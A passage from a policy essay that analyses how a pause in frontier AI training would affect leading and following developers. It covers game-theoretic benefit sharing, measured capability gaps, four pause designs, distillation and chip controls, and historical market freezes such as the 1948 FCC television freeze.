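The follower is much harder to persuade than the leader. If both pause, the follower will probably lose, so racing is its best chance of overtaking. If both states put *C* at 2, the leader would keep to a mutual pause with or without sharing, but the follower would keep to it only with sharing. A leader that wants a pause to last therefore has a selfish reason to offer good terms.

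Roussel and colleagues reach the same general conclusion, that a smaller winner's advantage leaves more room for a pause, but they do not discuss benefit sharing as a way to reduce that advantage. They say the advantage, *W*, depends on how hostile the states are, how far the benefits spill over, and how quickly victory would bring military superiority. A sharing term affects the spillovers most directly. If a state mainly fears military defeat, cheap access to foreign medicines will not lower *W* by much.

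Even when sharing works, the states have to trust each other. In the example with equal rivals, each would race if it expected the other to. With *W* at 0.7, *C* would have to be about 5.9 before a state would pause regardless of what its rival did. The states would still need inspections and a reliable way to detect cheating.

Governments also act on what they believe *C* to be. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control of AI has been rising since 2023, citing expert statements, American opinion polls, the Bletchley Park summit and the creation of AI safety institutes. But Trump rejected a slowdown even after the Hugging Face attack. Public concern may have grown without much changing what the people who would sign a treaty believe *C* to be.

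### Access without the ability to build

In the game, anything that raises the loser's payoff lowers *W*. For a real country, it matters a great deal what the leader shares.

Access to the best American model at a fair price would give a Brazilian bank most of what it wants from AI, but it would do very little for a Brazilian laboratory, because using a model does not teach engineers how to train one. Few people anywhere have that skill. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that the group most important to frontier development is probably in the hundreds.

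Engineers in the leading countries would also lose practice during a long training ban, but they would start with experience of frontier training and could keep working on their companies' existing models. When the ban ended, Brazil might use AI throughout its economy and still need years to build a frontier model of its own.

The supplier can also withdraw access. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could, if necessary, stop outsiders from using their AI models over the internet. They intend this to pressure countries that refuse to join, but the same method would work against a customer in a trade dispute. Mensch gave a similar warning about the French army becoming dependent on Anthropic.

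A country would be safer with its own copy of the model's weights, because nobody could take it back. For the same reason, a cautious leader would prefer to offer access through the developer's servers.

For countries without an AI laboratory, accepting a training ban in exchange for access to AI may still be a good deal. Ethiopia would gain cheap AI for its clinics and schools and give up little in return. The United Arab Emirates has more to lose from a ban, so the same access would compensate it much less fully than Ethiopia.

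### Catching up to what?

Catch-up terms would enable followers to build comparable models, but they might also spread the danger that a pause is meant to limit. The added danger depends on whether the leader's current models are safe. If they are, letting Mistral train an equally capable one adds little risk, and a capability ceiling at that level could be both fair and cautious. If today's best models can already help attackers break into banks or power stations, each additional laboratory that builds one adds much more risk.

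Some of the people behind the 2026 pause proposals think the frontier is already dangerous. Amodei's warning about a stronger swarm implies that the next level would be worse than the present one, so a pause could leave some room for trailing developers to catch up to today's models. An advocate who thinks development should have stopped two years ago cannot consistently allow this.

The effect of catch-up terms also depends on how many countries catch up. In the two-state game, a smaller gap makes a mutual pause easier to keep. The follower needs a *C* of only 1.59 when level with the leader, compared with 2.79 when clearly behind. But Roussel and colleagues expect additional players to make a pause harder to sustain. Catch-up terms could therefore steady an agreement between two powers if they helped China draw level, but undermine it if they helped ten countries reach the frontier.

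A narrower catch-up term could limit this problem. Followers might receive chips for running models, training for their engineers, and permission to build specialised systems for medicine or farming. The draft agreement already permits research on such applications. Followers would gain a skilled workforce without each developing a frontier general model. France would probably still object that this left it with the less important part of the industry.

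### When the leader stops paying

Under most sharing terms, the follower gives something up first and receives the promised benefits later. Once the follower has closed its training programme and its engineers have found other work, the leader has less reason to keep providing those benefits.

The game shows how much depends on this promise, but it assumes that the winner keeps a full 1 even when the loser gets 0.3. That may be roughly right for access to software, because a company can add new users without cutting off existing ones, although serving them takes chips. It is wrong for money, because every dollar the loser receives comes from the winner.

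Suppose the 0.3 does come out of the winner's 1. With equal rivals and *C* at 1.2, pausing together is worth 0.50 to each state. If a state that cheats and wins must still share, the expected value of cheating is only about 0.39, so the pause holds. If it can keep everything, the expected value is at least 0.55, even if its rival would have shared nothing with it after a loss. The sharing term then no longer prevents cheating, and it would be very difficult to force a state that has just won the race to superintelligence to share.

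Payments during the pause are easier to enforce, because the follower can threaten to resume training if the payments stop. Under MIRI's draft, however, a country must give 12 months' notice before it leaves. The Council and the technical body may use that year to make sure the country does not keep the means to pursue superintelligence, and the country must cooperate. This sensibly protects against a country joining to collect chips and then leaving, but it also weakens the follower's best threat if the leader breaks its promise.

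Complaining through the agreement might not help much either. MIRI says the Executive Council may arbitrate disputes, but the Council acts only when all its members agree. If Brazil complained that the United States had stopped providing access, the United States could block any decision.

For more reliable terms, followers could ask leaders to pay a year in advance into a fund that the leaders do not control, or to place chips in the followers' own territory, where a supplier cannot simply cut off the service. The second option is less secure under the draft, which allows for chips that the Council can disable remotely if inspectors cannot verify how their owners use them. The Council's need for unanimity would still give Brazil some protection, since Washington could not disable Brazil's chips without Beijing's consent.

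The members could also make the leader's permissions depend on sharing the technology, so that an American company could keep selling its best model abroad only while the promised access continued. An independent arbitrator would have to decide when the leader was in breach, and the United States would have to accept that arbitrator before it knew who would win the race. Countries considering such an offer would also look at how well the nuclear powers had kept their promises to share peaceful nuclear technology.

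## What each kind of pause does to the gap

Followers need catch-up terms only if a pause would otherwise leave them behind, which depends on its design. A worked example can show how much the effect varies between designs, but it needs a realistic starting point, and today's gap is harder to measure than most newspaper reports suggest.

### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines models' scores on many standard tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that between January and late May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 8 points on average, or four months. In an earlier analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025, it found a gap of about 7 points, or three months.

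The four-month figure comes from a lenient standard. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test scores, and counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of recalculations. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag was six months.

Followers are about equally far behind at breaking into computer systems. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai) released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack without help, it got as far as a model almost seven months older.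 Through most of 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

All these figures measure how long ago the leaders were where the followers are now. A follower may take longer than that to reach the leaders' present level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous newsletter writer scaling01 (2026) estimated both lags for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July. K3 was about five months behind by the usual measure. But on the trend of the best Chinese models, none would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after its release. Separate trends for Moonshot and Zhipu gave a little under nine months.

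The wait is longer because Mythos was a large jump, especially in cyber skills. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump. When AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested K3's cyber skills, it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 had rivalled American models on other tests, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) took it as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink, since Amodei had said only ten weeks earlier that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months for Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3.

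### What the measures miss

Developers can train their models to do well on public tests, and open-weight developers seem to do this more. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But private tests may underrate Chinese models, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run these models through outside hosting companies, which may serve a slightly worse version.

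Leaders also withhold some models from the public. Anthropic's staff were using a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead to account for this. The published lags are also for the best follower on each date, so Mistral or Bellamy's institute may trail by more than Epoch's average.

The measured gap also depends on the index. scaling01 found K3 less than two months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and about five months behind on Epoch's. The newsletter prefers Epoch's index because it accounts for each test's difficulty, while Artificial Analysis gives 58% of its weight to AI agents and short coding tasks. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used the Artificial Analysis index and estimated a gap of 3.4 months for GLM-5.2.

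Percentages are the most misleading way to report the gap. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models were 6% behind in June, down from 9% in May and 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. A gap of 3% can still mean months. K3's preliminary score on Epoch's index, 155.5, is only 3% below the 160 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, yet K3 was about five months behind. GPT-4 scored 126 on that index in March 2023, so most of a score of 160 reflects progress that every serious developer made long ago.

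### One example, four designs

The table is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that the leader scores 160 on Epoch's index and the follower 152, close to the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 in May 2026. It also assumes that each gains 15 points a year, a round number near the trends that scaling01 calculated for OpenAI (14.3), Moonshot (13.8) and Zhipu (16.2). At that rate, the follower needs 8/15 of a year, or 6.4 months, to reach 160.

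| Rule | Gap after one year | When the follower reaches 160 |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 8 points | After 6.4 months |
| Capability ceiling at 160 | None | After 6.4 months |
| Speed limit that halves both rates | 8 points | After 12.8 months |
| Training ban | About 8 points | After 15 months to 2 years |
| Release hold | 0 to 0.5 points in public, 8 to 15.5 in private | After 6.4 to 12.8 months |

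Under a **capability ceiling**, the follower keeps training and draws level in 6.4 months, provided it has enough chips. If it can only match the speed of the trends for Mythos, it will take nine to eleven months. Regulators could also set the ceiling above today's best model, at 170 for example. The leader would reach it in 8 months and the follower in 14.4, so the leader would have the best model for longer, but the two would still end up level.

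A **speed limit** leaves the gap at 8 points but doubles the time the follower needs to close it, to 12.8 months. Customers choosing between the two models see the same difference in quality as before, so the follower loses nothing with them. It does lose militarily, because the leading country would have a new weapon to itself for twice as long.

Published lags would show the change only gradually, because they are calculated from past progress. They would still be 6.4 months on the first day and would rise to 12.8 months over about a year. An opponent of the speed limit could point to a lag that grew every month even though the capability gap hadn't changed.

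These figures assume the limit slows everyone. Amodei's promise not to constrain those catching up would imply that it slows only the leader. In that case, the follower would close the gap by 7.5 points a year and catch up after 12.8 months, with both at 168.

**Training ban.** Suppose that matching the leader's model with today's methods takes nine times the computation the ban permits. The follower cannot do that legally, but it can wait for better methods that need less computation:

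waiting time in years = log(multiple of the permitted computation) ÷ log(yearly improvement in efficiency)

The follower starts out needing nine times the permitted computation. If the computation needed falls to a third each year, the estimate cited in MIRI's treaty proposal, the follower waits two years. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, it waits about 15 months. A six-month ban would end too soon for either rate to help much. At the slower rate, the follower would still need about five times the permitted computation when the ban ended.

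Figures from Epoch AI suggest that threefold is not too optimistic. Training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months later, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ and scored 7 points higher. That is a saving of almost threefold per year.

The gap seems to have narrowed much faster between a more recent pair of models. Kimi K2.5 came within 2 points of GPT-5 less than six months after it, using about an eleventh of the computation. But Epoch marks its figure for GPT-5's computation as speculative, and Moonshot may have achieved some of the reduction by copying rather than by finding better methods.

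The leader's methods also improve during the ban, and they might improve faster than the follower's because the leader has more chips for small experiments. If the leader's efficiency rises sixfold a year and the follower's only threefold, the leader can build a legal model as good as its old one after 15 months and then build better ones. The follower needs another nine months to reach that point. But if both improve at the same rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips is better off than it was in the race, because the ban holds both to the same limit on training.

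Regulators would also have to count post-training, which refines a pretrained model. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites an estimate that pretraining's share of computing power at OpenAI and Anthropic fell from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% by late 2026, while post-training's share rose from about 5% to 55%. A ban that counted only pretraining would leave most of the leading companies' training unrestricted.

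Under a **release hold**, the leader's public model stays at 160 while its private one reaches 175 after a year. If the follower keeps its normal speed, it reaches 160 within seven months, and the public sees two equal products. At the end of the year, the follower's private model is at 167, 8 points behind the leader's.

If the follower learns a lot from the leader's new releases, it will slow down when those releases stop. At half speed, it would have 159.5 points after a year. Public rankings would show a gap of half a point, the smallest ever, while the real gap had nearly doubled to 15.5 points. A government that relied on those rankings might conclude that its companies had lost their lead and lift the hold.

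### Followers who learn from the leader

Copying matters so much because the followers have far fewer chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times the computing power of the Chinese ones, according to ChinaTalk. Based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past, that should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation cuts this lead by 6.5 months, to 6.5 months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* also gives a lag of 6.5 months across dozens of tests.

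That estimate also implies that winning back half of the lead through distillation is like having four times as many chips. A sixteenfold advantage in computing power is four doublings, each adding a little over three months to the lead, so half of the lead is two doublings. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, reaches a similar estimate by a different method. Ho thinks distillation makes a follower's computing power go several times further, but probably not far enough to make up for a tenfold shortage. The two estimates are not independent, since both rely on experiments with one Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1.

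In those experiments, DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's answers. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a hard mathematics test. The largest of the smaller models scored 72.6%, but the smallest scored only 28.9%. A follower can therefore copy much of a leading model's ability, as long as it can afford to train a fairly large model.

Chinese companies have tried distillation on a large scale. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) described Anthropic's report that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. ChinaTalk mentions a later campaign by Alibaba of 151 million exchanges. Moonshot denies that K3's improvements came from distillation and credits design changes, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

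Followers also learn from published papers, from researchers who change jobs, and from knowing that something can be done. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, within seven months of its release. Several companies built their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Ho points out that in a race, the follower then has to spend perhaps three months on a new training run while the leader keeps advancing. Under a capability ceiling, the leader would still be at the same level when the follower finished.

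Copying can help a follower catch up with the leader but not overtake it. This limit matters most if the United States slows down alone. In the worked example, the simple calculation puts China 7 points ahead, at 167, after a year-long American halt. If China's pace halved once it had nobody left to copy, it would still reach the American level of 160 after 6.4 months, but it would end the year only 3.5 points ahead.

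mtslive, in *America First*, takes this argument further and suggests that a slowdown by the United States alone might work nearly as well as a global one. The post describes itself as speculation and asks for someone to measure how much of each foreign model comes from American ones. ChinaTalk has worked out the case in more detail. It expects limits on American companies' computing power or methods to cost them a good part of their lead without losing it.

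The institute's figures support that conclusion, although the reduction in the American lead is not small. If American laboratories gave up half their computing power, their computing advantage would fall from 16 times to 8 times, and their lead without distillation would fall from 13 months to a little under 10. If distillation still shortened the lead by 6.5 months, the actual lead would fall from 6.5 months to about 3.

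The opposite could happen if copying becomes harder. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic says its new safeguards have cut the data distillers can collect by 90% to 99%. But companies can't hide the code a model writes or the steps it takes on a customer's computer, as they can its reasoning, and resellers still offer access through other countries. Chinese developers are also closest to the frontier in coding, the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

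### Chips that pile up

Chips that companies buy during a training ban can form a "compute overhang", a stock of computing power that goes into training all at once when the ban ends.

Suppose American companies quadruple their chips during a two-year ban and Chinese companies double theirs. The American advantage grows from 16 times to 32. Each doubling adds just over three months, so the lead this advantage should eventually produce rises from 13 months to about 16. Chinese companies might catch up by the end of the ban through better methods and still fall behind again within a year. A pause that raised the compute limit in steps would delay this, since companies couldn't use all their new chips at once.

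China's position in chips worsened in late 2026. Computing power rented abroad makes up nearly a quarter of the country's supply and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. An American rule that took effect on 19 November covers the overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Some of these data centres will need permission to keep renting it to them after 17 February 2027.

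If Chinese companies lost all their rented computing power, the American advantage would rise from 16 times to about 21 times, adding little more than a month to the American lead. Some companies would suffer much more. VOA reports that a person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters its major releases might come more than a year apart, instead of every six months, if it lost all its overseas computing. Alibaba also depends heavily on foreign data centres, but it, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stocks of Nvidia chips, and all three have income from other businesses.

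Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and DeepSeek do not make a profit, so they need a steady supply of new models to raise money. An analyst at the financial firm Morningstar said that for them "stalling out is an existential risk". He was talking about chip controls, but a two-year training ban would also stall them. The measured gap between the two countries might stay the same while most of the Chinese start-ups disappeared, leaving the field to three conglomerates.

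Qian thinks China would not surge ahead during a slowdown, because it is short of advanced chips and memory rather than power. Some Americans worry that it would, because it generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian also doesn't expect many researchers to move. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

### Would racing have widened the gap?

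Whether a training ban helps the followers depends on how the gap would have changed without one, and scaling01's projections from two indexes point in opposite directions. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027, so a ban would protect the American leaders. On Epoch's index, Chinese models would never catch up, so a ban would help the followers.

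Epoch's index can also show how a race between two companies might turn out. Anthropic was gaining 18.1 points a year without Mythos Preview and 25 with it, while Zhipu was gaining 16.2. If Anthropic starts 8 points ahead, a year of racing puts it 10 points ahead at the slower rate or 17 at the faster one. A ban that held the gap at 8 would therefore keep Zhipu from falling another 2 to 9 points behind. The range is wide because of a single model, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public.

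In the summer of 2026 the followers seemed to be gaining. The lags AISI reported had narrowed, the percentages Bloomberg reported had shrunk, and there were signs that businesses had noticed. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, called it a breakout period for open models. They judged GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's fortune, whereas hardly anyone had used DeepSeek-R1 for valuable work.

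By late November the gap had started to widen. Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.5, was behind schedule and might not appear until 2027. Tencent said its model training would slow down. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic's best model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese one 47, and that the Chinese lag could grow from between three and six months to about nine. The missed release dates are stronger evidence than these figures, because the nine months are a projection and part of the 18-point difference comes from the new version of the index.

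Early in 2026 Tang Jie, who runs Zhipu, said the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening. But in June, when Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Fable in early 2027, Tang replied that it wouldn't take that long.

Nobody has shown that recursive self-improvement caused the change. It could widen the gap even if neither side bought another chip, but in April Epoch AI judged the effect "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" and expected it to grow within a few years. Anthropic's steep trend might be an early sign of it, but could also be the result of buying more chips or making a few good decisions. Chip controls and barriers to distillation explain the Chinese delays at least as well as self-improvement does, and both the companies themselves and outside analysts blame them.

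The evidence at the end of 2026 therefore suggests that the gap is widening, which would make a freeze better for Chinese followers than continued racing. In July, the opposite would have been easier to argue. The trend could turn again. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows China's technology industry, calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs.

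Washington can change this baseline. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes a choice between enforcing the controls firmly and trading them away in a deal with China. Firm enforcement leaves China with less to lose from a freeze. If the United States trades the controls away first, Chinese companies can expect to do better in a race, so Beijing has less reason to stop.

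## What past freezes did for firms already in the market

No freeze on AI training has lasted long enough to show who gains from one. But governments have kept newcomers out of other markets, sometimes for years, and those cases give some evidence of how this affects companies already in the market.

### The television freeze of 1948

On 30 September 1948 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) stopped acting on applications for new television stations. In 1945 it had adopted a table that assigned channels to cities. Stations on the same channel interfere if they are too close together, and evidence at a 1948 hearing had cast serious doubt on the table's engineering. Every new licence would make the table harder to correct, according to the FCC's *Sixth Report and Order* (1952).

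The commission's chairman, Wayne Coy, thought the work would take at least six months and more realistically nine, according to Variety's *FCC Tele Freeze* (1948). Goldsmith (1949), in *Television Status and Trends*, expected the freeze to end by early summer. In early 1951 Coy still hoped to finish before the freeze's third anniversary, according to the trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting (1951). The commission lifted the freeze in April 1952, after three and a half years. According to the industry newsletter Television Digest (1954), an argument about colour television caused at least two years of the delay. A six-month AI training ban that overran by the same factor would also last three and a half years.

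More than 700 applications were pending when the freeze began, according to Broadcast Pioneers of Colorado's *The TV Freeze*. The commission had already authorised just over 100 stations. More than half were not yet on the air, but their owners could keep building. Broadcasting (1950) counted 51 stations at the start of 1949 and 97 at the end. Time's *TV Thaw* put the number at 108 when the freeze ended, so the industry had more than doubled without admitting anyone new.

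In July 1951 the commission also began considering existing stations' requests to transmit temporarily at higher power, while newcomers still had to wait. WWL, a New Orleans radio station, had applied for a television licence in March 1948. It was still waiting four years later, when it bought an advertisement alongside the commission's final report to say that the city urgently needed more television.

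### What happened to the four networks

A television network supplies programmes to local stations and sells advertising across all of them. The United States had four: NBC, CBS, ABC and DuMont, which also made television sets. In a city with only one station, all four competed for the same evening hours.

DuMont's new Pittsburgh station was the only one authorised in the city, and the freeze was holding up every rival. Television Digest (1948) wrote in November 1948 that this put the station in a "strategic bargaining position". DuMont offered time on it to all four networks.

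In most other cities DuMont had to get airtime on stations owned by other companies. Late in 1950 the commission was considering an order that would have reduced stations' bargaining power over the networks. One objection, according to Television Digest, was that ABC and DuMont could not always deliver the programmes that stations requested. If that was true, the shortage of stations was only one of DuMont's problems.

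The commission proposed a new channel plan in 1951. Television Digest (1951) judged NBC "best situated of all" because it had the strongest network ties and owned five key stations. ABC also owned five stations, the legal limit. It thought the plan was sound, although as a network it had as much to lose as DuMont. CBS was short of stations in several important cities, including Chicago, Boston and San Francisco, and the newsletter expected it to ask for more channels there. The commission had rejected DuMont's own plan, which aimed to let four networks compete.

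The final plan provided for 2,053 stations in 1,291 communities. The existing stations all used twelve channels in the very high frequency (VHF) band, but many of the new ones had to use ultra-high frequency (UHF) channels, which most television sets of the time could not receive without an adapter. DuMont had warned that in cities with only one or two VHF channels it would have to rely on UHF stations, which would put it at a severe competitive handicap (text in Broadcasting Telecasting, 1952). According to a later report in Broadcasting Telecasting, the dissenting commissioner Robert Jones charged that the plan favoured VHF stations in large markets.

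In the FCC's 1952 spectrum allocation, DuMont wanted stations that each covered a large area, so that more cities could receive four of them. The larger networks, especially CBS, preferred to give each community at least one station. That used up channels and left fewer places with room for a fourth network. This account comes from a passage in the book *The Political Spectrum*, copied to a mailing list under the title *Bert might enjoy reading about the 1952 FCC spectrum allocation decision*.

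DuMont closed in August 1956, according to Akarinohon's *DuMont Television Network*, which treats the freeze as one of several causes. ABC was also weak but survived, helped by a 1953 merger with a cinema chain that had money to invest. A U.S. Senate committee report from the mid-1950s complained that two networks had "inordinate control" of television.

This history fits the lock-in argument but is an imperfect test of it, because NBC and CBS had been strong in radio for two decades and would probably have led in television anyway. The freeze protected the stations they already supplied from new local rivals for three and a half years. The 1952 plan then made much of that advantage permanent by putting many newcomers on worse channels.

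### Doctor-owned hospitals

American hospitals provide a second case, with better data on entry. The Affordable Care Act, President Obama's 2010 health reform, effectively banned new doctor-owned hospitals by shutting them out of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people (UNC, *Time to Consider a New Look at Physician-Owned Hospitals to Increase Competition*, 2020). Few hospitals can manage without Medicare patients. Existing doctor-owned hospitals could stay open, but the law froze their expansion too (Rigney, *Reconsidering the ACA’s ban on physician-owned hospitals*).

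Elizabeth Plummer and William Wempe of Texas Christian University studied the 106 doctor-owned hospitals in Texas, about 40% of the national total. They used annual survey data from 2008 to 2012, covering the two years before and after the law, and also looked for owners who had reacted before the restrictions began. They concluded that the law "effectively eliminated" the formation of new doctor-owned hospitals, according to HealthExec's *Study*.

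The law fairly clearly caused the change, because it removed a source of income that a new hospital needs. Comparing the years before and after a law is often weak evidence, and these years included a financial crisis, but the national figures also fit this explanation. The number of doctor-owned hospitals grew from 67 in the early 2000s to about 250 in 2010, then abruptly stopped growing (Mandelberg, 2024).

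Plummer and Wempe measured entry but not how much the ban was worth to competing hospitals. A study for two hospital associations projected that if a doctor-owned hospital opened near a full-service rural one, the older hospital's margins would fall significantly, because the new hospital would attract healthier and better-insured patients (American Hospital Association's *New Study Demonstrates How Physician-owned Hospitals Threaten Patient Care in Rural Communities* (2025)). The associations represent the competing hospitals and published the study to defend the ban, but it also implies that the ban protects their members' income. The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, the potential owners of the new hospitals, attributes the ban to "intense lobbying" by those same associations (*End restrictions on physician-owned hospitals to expand quality care*).

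The total gain to incumbents was probably modest. In 2010 doctor-owned hospitals made up about 4% of the country's roughly 6,000 hospitals, and their number was growing by perhaps 20 a year. At that rate, ten years without a ban would have added about 200, so most hospitals would never have had one nearby. The ban was also more one-sided than an AI training ban would be, because other hospitals could keep expanding, while a training ban would stop the leader's model from improving too.

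### Halts on data centres

The closest present-day example is the American moratoria on data centres, where companies train and run AI models. Residents want them because they worry about electricity prices, water and noise. Few are trying to slow AI itself, but the rules still affect companies that have already built data centres differently from those that have not.

Texas's freeze went furthest and was reversed soonest. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres seeking grid connections and paused new approvals. The pause affected more than 1,800 projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn*. On 21 September he also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centre projects. An automated system kept approving some permits until the regulator shut it down in October.

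Abbott lost his bid for re-election on 3 November. Ten days later his office told the regulator that the grid operator had finished gathering information, and the regulator was issuing permits again by 16 November (Mesa (2026), in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). The grid operator was not due to report its full findings until 10 December, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. One of the first permits went to SpaceX, for a $24 billion data centre (Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*). The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new moratorium in January, so developers are hurrying to get approvals before then. AI companies that knew when a training ban would start could likewise begin their largest training runs the month before.

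Other governments have ordered or proposed halts of their own:

- **New York** acted before Texas, ordering the first statewide pause on 14 July, for up to a year. It covers sites that could draw at least 50 megawatts, but exempts projects whose permit applications were already complete (Randolph (2026), in *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold*).
- **New Mexico's** governor-elect, Deb Haaland, has promised a pause on her first day in office, and legislators are discussing one of 18 months. A legislator who helped to bring a giant data centre for Oracle and OpenAI to the state now supports a moratorium on new ones, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026).
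- **Congress** has two identical bills, from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, that would stop construction nationwide until it passes AI safeguards (Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation*).

Garofalo and Adelson report in *What a Data Center Moratorium Can Buy* that Ohio, Oregon and Arizona have not restricted construction but have stopped giving new data centres some of the tax breaks that earlier ones received. A new site in those states will have to compete with older ones that public money helped to build.

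So far the moratoria have delayed very little construction. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked them project by project and found only three likely delays, totalling about 2.3 gigawatts. It expects 38 gigawatts to come online in 2027 (Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*). Its count left out the Texas permit pause. The main reason for the small effect is that moratoria rarely apply to projects that already have approval, much as the 1948 freeze allowed permit holders to finish their stations.

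Owners of existing data centres should gain if demand keeps growing while supply can't. But they already had plenty of pricing power, since vacancy in the main American markets had fallen to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, before New York's moratorium (Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*). New York also has little existing capacity that could benefit. The state had nine large data centres with a combined 205 megawatts and plans for another 9,797, according to Getlen (2026), in *New York’s Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses*. Texas had 7,036 megawatts. Getlen asks why developers wouldn't build in another state.

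Singapore's government approved no new data centres from 2019 until it invited applications for a pilot in July 2022, though Google and others completed projects they had started earlier (JLL's *APPD Market Report Article*). By 2022 less than 2% of capacity was vacant, and the shortage had pushed prices up, according to iTnews Asia's *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand*. But the property consultancy Colliers expected rents to rise by only about 3% a year (Asia Press Wire's *Data centre rents in Singapore set to keep rising amid high demand* (2022)). That was less than Singapore's inflation at the time.

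When Singapore reopened its data centre market, it awarded 80 megawatts to four applicants, about 8% of the country's existing capacity. Neighbouring markets had grown quickly during the freeze, according to DC Byte's *Singapore Data Centre Market* (2023). Owners of data centres in Singapore got full buildings and firmer rents, but customers who didn't need to be in Singapore went elsewhere. Customers can switch to a foreign AI model even more easily than they can move servers, so a training ban in one country would protect its leading companies only as long as foreign models were worse or unavailable.

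A pause on AI would also affect these landlords differently from a pause on building. Shares in Digital Realty and Equinix, two of the largest data centre owners, fell on the Monday after Amodei's September essay on fears that slower AI development might reduce demand for space. Andrew Batson, who leads data centre research at the property firm JLL, thought the fears were overdone because most future growth will come from people using models rather than from training them (CNBC's *Potential AI slowdown is not end of the world*).

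### If the best model becomes a commodity

In television, hospitals and Singapore's data centres, newcomers either could not enter or had to accept something worse. A cap on AI capability at the leader's level would instead let followers catch up. Customers would then have little reason to pay extra for the leader's model, and companies would compete on price. This is the best argument against the claim that a pause locks in today's leaders.

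Suppose Company A charges $10 for a unit of AI work that costs it $3 to deliver. Company B catches up under the ceiling, but it has fewer chips and less practice, so the same work costs it $4. B charges $8, A matches it, and they keep cutting until the price is close to $4. A can still undercut B slightly and keep most of its customers, but its profit per unit has fallen from $7 to about $1.

In this example, the ceiling takes away most of A's profit but brings B little business. The customers gain the most. B would do better if it had lower costs than A, as some efficient Chinese developers might, or if customers wanted a second supplier for safety. A would do better if its customers found it hard to switch.

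How quickly this happens depends partly on how fast the price of a fixed level of capability falls. Published estimates disagree widely:

- Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* followed the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on one general-knowledge test. It fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process) between November 2022 and October 2024. That is about 19-fold a year.
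- Epoch AI compared several tests in March 2025 and found falls of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task and the level of performance, with a median of 50-fold.
- Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower fall of 5-fold to 10-fold a year. They looked at what it cost to run a whole test, which also counts the extra tokens that newer models use when they reason at length.

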